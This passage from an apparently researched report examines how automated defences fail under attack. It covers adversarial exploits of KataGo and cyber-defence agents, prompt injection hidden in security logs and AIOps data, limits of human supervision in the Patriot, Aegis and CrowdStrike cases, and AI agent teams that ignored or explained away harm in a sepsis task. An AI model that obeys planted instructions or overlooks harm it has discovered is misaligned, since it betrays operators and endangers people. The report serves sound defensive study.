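| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the attack can defend against all of the variations about equally well, but training KataGo against one shape did not reliably help it against others. The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness, needlessly giving away two stones. An attacker that exploited this won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

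The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65 percent win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27 percent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, they used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train the defender to resist them. But the last attacker still needed only 26 percent as much computing as the defender's entire training, and the attacker that won 81 percent at 512 positions needed less than 5 percent.

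Training against a variety of opponents may make an agent somewhat harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods in a two-player game by freezing each policy and training an exploiter against it. Policies trained alongside other learning players were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without them, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every policy.

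### Practice against a copy

All these attackers could play as many games as they needed against an exact copy of the defender, which did not change while they practised. When they lost a game, they lost only computing time. Someone attacking a real defence may have none of these advantages.

Commercial security software is the closest parallel to KataGo, because an attacker can buy it and test it privately. An enemy with a captured air-defence system would still need a realistic simulation of everything around it.

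To test an attack made without a copy of the target, Wang and colleagues played their opponent against two other strong Go programs it had never practised against. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates would be too low for an attacker with one chance, but at 6.1 percent, an attacker who could make 11 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

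Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero, winning six out of nine games. A person who understood the general idea could adapt it to a program that the automated attacker had never practised against. But the researchers first had to find the weakness, which they did using a copy of KataGo. An enemy could similarly find a weakness in one defence product and then use it against similar products that it cannot obtain.

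Go also makes a policy easy to test because the rules and the winner are always clear. A defence agent has to act on incomplete information, and its owner may not know whether it made the right choice. These conditions make attacks harder to practise, but they also make it harder for developers to find the agent's weaknesses.

### Network defenders in a simulator

Many researchers train network defence agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that scored well. These agents learn a policy before the attack, whereas Booker and Musman's planner searches for a response during it. Much of this work uses CybORG, an open-source simulator, and the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on CybORG.

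In the second CAGE challenge, the attacker starts on an ordinary user's computer and tries to reach and disrupt an operational server. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) lists the defender's main actions: monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up decoys, remove a threat, or restore a machine. The defender doesn't see the attacker directly, so it has to infer from alerts which machines are compromised.

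*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes a scoring scheme in which the best possible score is zero. The scheme subtracts 0.1 when the attacker gains full control of a machine, 10 when the attacker disrupts a critical server, and 1 when the defender restores a machine. An agent scored this way should be willing to restore up to ten machines to prevent one disruption.

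Trained agents do well against the attackers they were prepared for. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports the challenge organisers' baseline scores for 100-step games against an attacker that heads straight for the server. A defender that did nothing scored −1,134, a simple rule for restoring machines scored −184, and a trained agent scored −30. But the challenge had only three built-in attackers, including one that did nothing.

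The fourth challenge is more realistic. Five agents defend a larger network, each of which sees only part of it. Restoring a machine takes five time steps and removing a threat takes three. The score also falls when simulated users cannot do their work.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that CAGE 4 scores are much less precise than they look. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 scenarios could differ by up to 14.9 points because the policy chooses partly at random. The first and second entries on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart. For one leading defender, penalties for restoring machines accounted for 41 percent of the points lost.

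### Attackers the agents had not met

Rice and colleagues also changed the standard attacker slightly, keeping its available actions but altering the odds of choosing each one. The new attacker took full control of machines faster, usually returned to machines it already controlled, and spent more of its time causing damage. The researchers set these odds by hand, without searching for weaknesses in any particular defender.

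The two leading defenders lost about six times as many points to this attacker. The score of KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, fell from −187 to −1,116, and that of H-MARL Expert, which divides the work into subtasks, fell from −136 to −843. These differences are far too large to be random variation.

A more destructive attacker would hurt any defender, however, so the drop alone doesn't reveal a flaw in the policy. Rice and colleagues also ran a rule-based defender that could read the simulator's true state, including exactly which machines the attacker held. Their figures imply that it scored about −275 against the same attacker, so most of the damage was avoidable in principle. But the comparison doesn't show whether the policy did worse because it chose badly or because it had poorer information.

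In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against each defender. One language model read a summary of earlier attacks and proposed a strategy, and another turned the strategy into a program. The researchers ran the program against the frozen defender and used the results to train the first model. They also trained more conventional attackers, without language models, by reinforcement learning.

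| Defender | Standard attacker | Conventional trained attacker | Trained language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP (graph-based) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Independent agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

The language-model attackers did by far the most damage in all four cases. Against the second version of H-MARL, the conventional trained attacker did less damage than the standard one, so training does not guarantee a strong attacker.

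H-MARL Expert scored almost the same against the trained attacker (−850) as against Rice and colleagues' hand-set one (−843). The two teams ran separate tests, so the similarity may be partly luck. But an enemy may not need to study this defender if concentrating on damage works as well. KEEP lost nearly twice as much to the trained attacker as to the hand-set one, which suggests that training against that specific defender made the attack more effective.

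Masukawa and colleagues also tested a defender in another simulator, CyberWheel, where the defender earns points mainly through decoys. Its average score fell from 4,575 to 36 against an attacker that had learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, since the machine might be a decoy. The attacker could use only information that a real intruder could observe. The drop in score shows that the decoys stopped working, but it may overstate the extra harm to real machines, because an attacker that avoids decoys lowers the defender's score even if it achieves nothing else.

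The settings in the paper imply that training involved around 2,400 trial attacks on each defender in the CAGE simulator, on top of thousands of recorded games. Few intruders could attempt that against a working network unnoticed. They would instead need a copy of the defender and a simulator that resembled the target closely enough.

Developers can use the same method to improve a defender. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024), defenders trained against attackers that learn also did well against scripted attackers they had not faced in training. However, defenders trained to expect the worst case, an attacker who knew a great deal, settled on worse responses than they could have found.

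So far these are mostly weaknesses of research prototypes. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in regular use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Organisations do automate responses, but with fixed playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known warning sign appears.

### When the evidence contains instructions

Defence agents can also use language models, which need no training on the particular network. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes one such agent that matched the strongest learned agent from the second CAGE challenge without retraining. Security teams also use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses, and some systems let the model carry out the response itself.

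These models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data they analyse. The models receive both their owner's instructions and the data as text and have no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so a model may read the text correctly and still follow the attacker's instructions.

A security agent has to read text written by attackers, because that text is the evidence it examines. When somebody tries to log in, the system records the username they typed. A web server records the address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. An intruder can choose all of these, and so can put a message in the logs without a password or access to the logs themselves.

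In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often instructions hidden in security logs mislead a model that reads them. They generated artificial logs, added instructions to the records of attacks, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted an injection as successful if, for example, the model called an attack harmless, left it out of the summary or recommended doing nothing.

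They tried four kinds of injected text. Orders to disregard earlier instructions rarely worked, and neither did text disguised as encoded data. False claims of authority were much more effective, as was text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind in each case, out of 120 attacks.

| Protection | Classifying an event | Summarising it | Recommending a response |
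|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels marking log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang report averages over all four kinds of text, which fall from 26.6 percent without protection to 11.8 percent with a fixed set of answers. Those averages understate the risk, since an attacker has no reason to use the kinds that fail. For classification, the filter held up better than the fixed answers against the most effective text, although their averages were close. Fixed answers prevent the model from writing something unexpected, but the model can still pick the wrong option.

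Summaries were especially risky because the model could omit an attack without calling it harmless. A check that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these failures. An analyst reading a summary that omitted the attack would have little reason to open the original log.

Misleading the model once may not be enough to hide an intrusion that leaves several records. If the model misclassified each record independently 33 percent of the time, an intrusion that left five records would go completely unnoticed only 0.4 percent of the time. The errors are probably not independent, though, because the same text could easily mislead the same model all five times. By contrast, an attacker who wants to provoke a harmful response may need to succeed only once.

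Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied that second danger in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025) by attacking AIOps agents, which monitor computer systems and fix faults. According to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025), false data in the monitoring records led the agents to make harmful repairs, such as replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version. The attacker didn't have to break in to make that change, because the agent already had permission to do so.

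*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that cleaning the monitoring data according to its structure blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. Monitoring data often has a predictable format, which makes suspicious text easier to remove. But the same cleaning could destroy evidence in a security log, where an investigator may need the exact words an intruder typed.

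### Protections against an attacker who adapts

Pandey and Bhujang's attackers used fixed texts and could not watch the results and try again. As with image classifiers, attackers who adapt do much better. *AutoPI* (2026) cites tests in which adaptive attackers with full knowledge of the systems succeeded more than half the time against each of eight protections designed for agents. The tests used general-purpose agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to security products, whose attackers may never see how the agent responded.

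*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences made agents more likely to follow injected instructions, apparently by distracting them. Without a defence, the open model Qwen-2.5-14B followed the simplest type of injection in all 144 tests. Agents sometimes expressed doubts about an injected instruction but carried it out anyway.

Newer models are harder to mislead. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find injections, then used those injections to train its models to resist them. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and that GPT-5.6, the company's latest model in July 2026, was highly robust across a broad set of tests. OpenAI still described robustness as "far from solved". Pandey and Bhujang's rates for an older, smaller model are therefore probably too high for current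 ones, but it is unknown how much newer models have improved on security logs.

Even if these agents resisted injected instructions, they would still not be reliable defenders. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading language models the disk contents and security alerts from ten compromised cloud machines and asked them to work out what had happened and plan the repairs. The models usually found the problems that alerts pointed to, but often missed intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any of the machines. An attacker who knew this could set off an obvious alert in one place and work quietly in another.

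## How human correction weakens at speed

Attackers have misled fixed rules, classifiers and agents, so the damage depends partly on whether people catch the resulting errors. Chiment's second objection to automation was that faster decisions leave people less opportunity to catch them. To correct an automated defence, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the authority to intervene, and intervene in time.

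If the supervisor fails at any of these steps, the error gets through. A supervisor with a 90 percent chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones would correct only about 66 percent of errors (0.9⁴). Speed affects the last step most directly, but it also leaves less time to notice and understand.

### Wrong actions before a stop

When a system takes many small actions, such as blocking network addresses, the number of errors before somebody stops it is

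wrong actions = actions per minute × share wrong × minutes until the stop.

Suppose a system takes 30 actions a minute, and its supervisor needs four minutes to notice a problem, find the cause and switch the system off. The system takes 120 actions in that time. At its normal error rate of 5 percent, 6 of them are wrong. If an attacker finds an exploit that raises the rate to 80 percent, 96 are wrong.

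People notice frequent errors sooner than rare ones. Suppose the supervisor checks one action in 20, picked at random, and always recognises a wrong one. The system then takes 20 wrong actions on average by the time the supervisor catches one, whatever the error rate. That takes about 13 minutes if 5 percent of actions are wrong and 50 seconds if 80 percent are. The exploit does its extra damage after that first catch, because each minute spent finding the cause adds 24 wrong actions instead of 1.5.

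Human correction weakens further as the machine gets faster. If the machine takes 60 actions a minute and the supervisor can still check only 1.5 of them, each wrong action has a one-in-40 chance of being checked. The average number of wrong actions up to and including the first one checked then rises to 40.

The formula is less useful for interceptors, because a single wrong launch can kill people. The supervisor has to complete all four steps before launch, or in the few seconds when the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

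### The CrowdStrike update

The largest recent case of an automated system acting faster than its supervisors could correct it involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update described suspicious behaviour for Falcon to detect. It referred to a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. An automated validator should have caught the mismatch, but a bug in the validator let the update through.

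CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, or about 109,000 a minute on average. Most organisations would consider that a quick response to a fault discovered in the middle of the night.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many crashed again on restarting, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand, often one machine at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The number of Windows computers running Falcon took ten days to return to about 99 percent of its earlier level.

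CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the main program, but not updates of this kind. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages. If it had sent this one to 1 percent of the affected computers first and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a staged release leaves the other computers without new protection while they wait, which matters more as attackers exploit newly published flaws faster.

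### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and starting its descent at about 18,000 feet. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

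The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The designers had made these broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but little that would have helped them notice the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned of it. (A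 power failure might have silenced the simpler signal too, in which case the missing codes would have made no difference.)

Their training also discouraged them from looking for an error. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in identifying false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, so waiting would have seemed very risky.

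According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder and found that the crew that shot it down had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes, because they allowed a crew to fire in self-defence based on a classification that could easily be wrong.

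### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier from central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two accounts of the incident differ on important points.

The first comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the sequence begins with radar interference, which caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's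 own seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's summary, which describes a human error shared by three groups. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

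If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the officer did not know or remember which mode the batteries were in. The same order was a precaution in one mode and a command to fire in the other. Central Command's version raises a different question, how much a second battery's report adds to the first. If two batteries each mistake an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both do so once in a million. If the same interference or software misleads both, the second report seems to confirm the first but adds almost no information.

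### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the war. It was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board asked for more operator control, better identification equipment and better links between air-defence systems.

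The low number of missiles also explains how a very accurate system can have a high proportion of false engagements. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005 percent. But crews fired only 11 times, at nine genuine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly. An operator who knew that the system almost never misclassified an aircraft could easily have concluded, wrongly, that almost every missile on the screen was real.

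The board nevertheless considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. A slower procedure might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let one of those missiles through.

Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. Much of the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace. Hawley calls its algorithms brittle, meaning they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and writes that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

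The Army did not heed the warning, partly because it was so pleased with Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards it reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order in the F/A-18 case, because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and typical of hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

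Monitoring is also difficult. Up to 40 American Patriot batteries were deployed for 30 days and had nine missiles to engage, so a battery could expect one engagement every 133 days. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Operators who have been watching a quiet screen need time to work out what is happening, and they may not manage it within that minute. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

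After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force first barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This effectively removed them from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for permission, though no more missiles came. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to approve each engagement, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

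### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems have broadly similar automatic modes, but the two services used them very differently. This suggests that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, depends partly on the organisation.

| | Patriot in the Army, around 2003 | Aegis in the Navy |
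|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement as the default | People make the decisions, even when automatic functions are on |
| Identifying a track | Mostly left to the software | Several qualified sailors take part |
| Training | Rote drills; trust the system | Equipment may be faulty; never stop studying it |

Kahn and colleagues add that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human confirmation therefore did not guarantee that a person made the decision. Semi-automatic operation fits the British account of the Tornado, in which the crew launched the missile, better than it fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

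The Navy's approach also had a weakness. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that identification equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sailors to gather information about an aircraft that did not reply from as many sources as possible. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew were to assume the aircraft was an enemy, so a Tornado with a dead transponder would have been no safer under that rule.

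The comparison is also too small to establish which approach is safer. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries operated in different places against different threats, and Kahn and colleagues do not say how often either system encountered a friendly aircraft it might have mistaken for an enemy.

### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike inquiries into single accidents, experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants made a first choice, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers varied how reliable they said that source was. Participants could then change their answer.

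People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and how favourably the adviser was described also affected how often people switched. The participants were members of the public, so the results provide little direct evidence about trained crews, but they suggest that a short introduction to a system could make operators trust it more without making them better at judging when to trust it.

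In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its mark. Participants had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could reconsider.

The researchers had told people that the robot could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, people still reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, so they would have done better to ignore the robot.

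If a supervisor deferred to an automated defence two times out of three, they would correct only a third of the wrong actions they checked. In the earlier example, the average number of wrong actions by the time the supervisor caught one would rise from 20 to 60. This is only a rough illustration, because Holbrook's participants had no training for their deliberately difficult memory task, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

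A medical trial suggests that professionals are vulnerable too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for those with unaltered suggestions. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, far longer than a Patriot crew has for one track.

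Automation bias can also persist for years, so extra time helps only if somebody uses it to question the system. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which relied on faulty accounting software to prosecute 736 people who ran its branches. The organisation had plenty of time and evidence to discover the fault, but found it easier to believe that hundreds of its branch managers had stolen money.

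### Deadlines set by the threat and by the organisation

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation from pressure that an organisation creates. Their example of the inherent kind is nuclear early warning, since a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI might detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to respond. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so they would have to check the system's report. If the check takes longer than the time AI saved, they have less time to respond than before.

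Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced pressure with an example from attack rather than defence, citing press investigations of Israeli software that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged the team by how many targets it produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was male. The software reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military has disputed these accounts.

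If they are accurate, the enemy did not impose the 20-second limit. Reviewing 100 targets for ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, which three people could do in a working day. A security team can put itself under the same kind of pressure by rewarding analysts for the number of alerts they close.

Blame can have a similar effect. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrides a system will probably be held personally responsible, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. In air defence, an override that lets a real missile through could also kill the operator.

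The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced both kinds of pressure. A real anti-radiation missile would have left them about a minute to respond, whatever the Army did. But the Army added to the urgency by training them to fire early, and it sent them to war without equipment that would have helped them use that minute. Better links to headquarters could have helped without slowing the response to a real missile.

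Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### When people make the mistake

Human judgement can fail under pressure even when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, its crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark in the same waters a year earlier.

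According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. It concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. The error was close to the reverse of automation bias, because the crew trusted what they expected to see over what the instruments showed.

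The 2024 shootdown by another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, is harder to attribute to people or machines alone. On 22 December, after a Houthi drone and cruise missile attack in the Red Sea, Gettysburg's crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected safely. The ship also fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, which found faults in the ship's identification system and data link. The watch crew did not know that the identification system was not working.

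The crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting, and had taken no part in planning the American attack on the Houthis the day before. The investigators held the captain responsible and judged the decision to shoot wrong given all the information available. They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which also affected other ships.

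A human decision to fire based on faulty identification data is poor evidence that people are less reliable than machines, because an automatic mode using the same data might also have fired, perhaps sooner. The case shows that a call to stop has no effect unless it reaches the person who can act on it.

Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, and commentators quickly blamed a machine's error. All six airmen survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the incident to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without saying whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) drew lessons about AI. It described a Patriot battery as the most widely suspected cause but also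 mentioned a report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

Later reporting supported the view that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. According to sources cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be involved. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. According to The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026), an unconfirmed video seems to show the fighter attacking from close enough for the pilot to recognise the F-15E by sight, but it is unclear whether the pilot acted deliberately.

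No official findings appear to have been published by early December 2026. On present evidence, the incident probably involved a human pilot, and it doesn't support any conclusion about automated air defence. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Central Command's preliminary statement doesn't cover whether automation played a part, so this more recent loss calls for the same caution.

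In some tasks, human intervention makes things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a catapult launch is much the same each time, and nobody is trying to deceive the computer. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he also thinks that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed.

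### Automated checkers

If people are too slow to check a machine, another program might be able to check it at the same speed. The best evidence on this comes from studies of teams of AI agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found across 12 tasks that teams of models behaved less ethically than one might expect from the individual models. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then investigated why this happened and whether agents checking each other would help.

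In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

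With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the team's results on another task.

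Reviews did not consistently close the gap, whether Srinivasan and colleagues used dedicated reviewers, had programmers review one another, or had the manager review everyone. Telling reviewers to look specifically for dangers in the system as a whole did not consistently close it either. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anybody's work, was more effective, especially when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document.

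The table shows the sepsis task results for all five models. The last column gives the share of each improvement that Srinivasan and colleagues could explain statistically by whether any agent tested the complete system, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
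| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

These behaviours closely match the conditions for human correction. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the whole system, and therefore less likely to notice the harm. When they did notice it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The safety lead had a reason to look and the authority to act. This explanation worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

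Independence may matter as well. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With one older model, teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did when an ethics lead had authority over the team but was outside the normal chain of command.

The experiments were quite unlike a defence under attack. The agents were building software rather than choosing responses against a deadline, and nobody was trying to deceive them. All the agents came from one company, and a model from the same family judged their behaviour. The results support giving an automated checker a clear task and the power to block an action, but they don't show how well the checker would work against an adversary.

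An adversary would look for an exploit that works against both programs. In the earlier example, an exploit caused 96 wrong actions in four minutes. A checker that caught 90 percent of them would let about 10 through. If the exploit also worked against the checker 80 percent of the time, at least 77 would get through. This is a realistic risk when both programs use the same model or read the same logs, since text planted for one would also reach the other. Using a different model and a separate data source should reduce the overlap, though an attacker who knew about both could try to exploit each in turn.

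The checker will also block some correct actions. If the system takes 30 actions a minute, 95 percent of them correct, and the checker wrongly blocks 2 percent of the correct ones, it will stop about 34 correct defensive actions an hour. If it also catches 90 percent of the wrong actions, it will block another 81. People could review everything it blocked, but they would face about 115 actions an hour, or nearly two a minute, and the correct ones would wait for a decision while the attack continued.

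## When automation pays: a break-even calculation

Automating the decision to deploy a defence helps when the defender would otherwise decide too late, but it does harm if an attacker has learned to mislead the automated system. A simple model can compare these effects by calculating the share of attacks for which the defender deploys the right defence in time. The inputs below are hypothetical, so the results illustrate only how the terms interact.

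### People against an unsupervised machine

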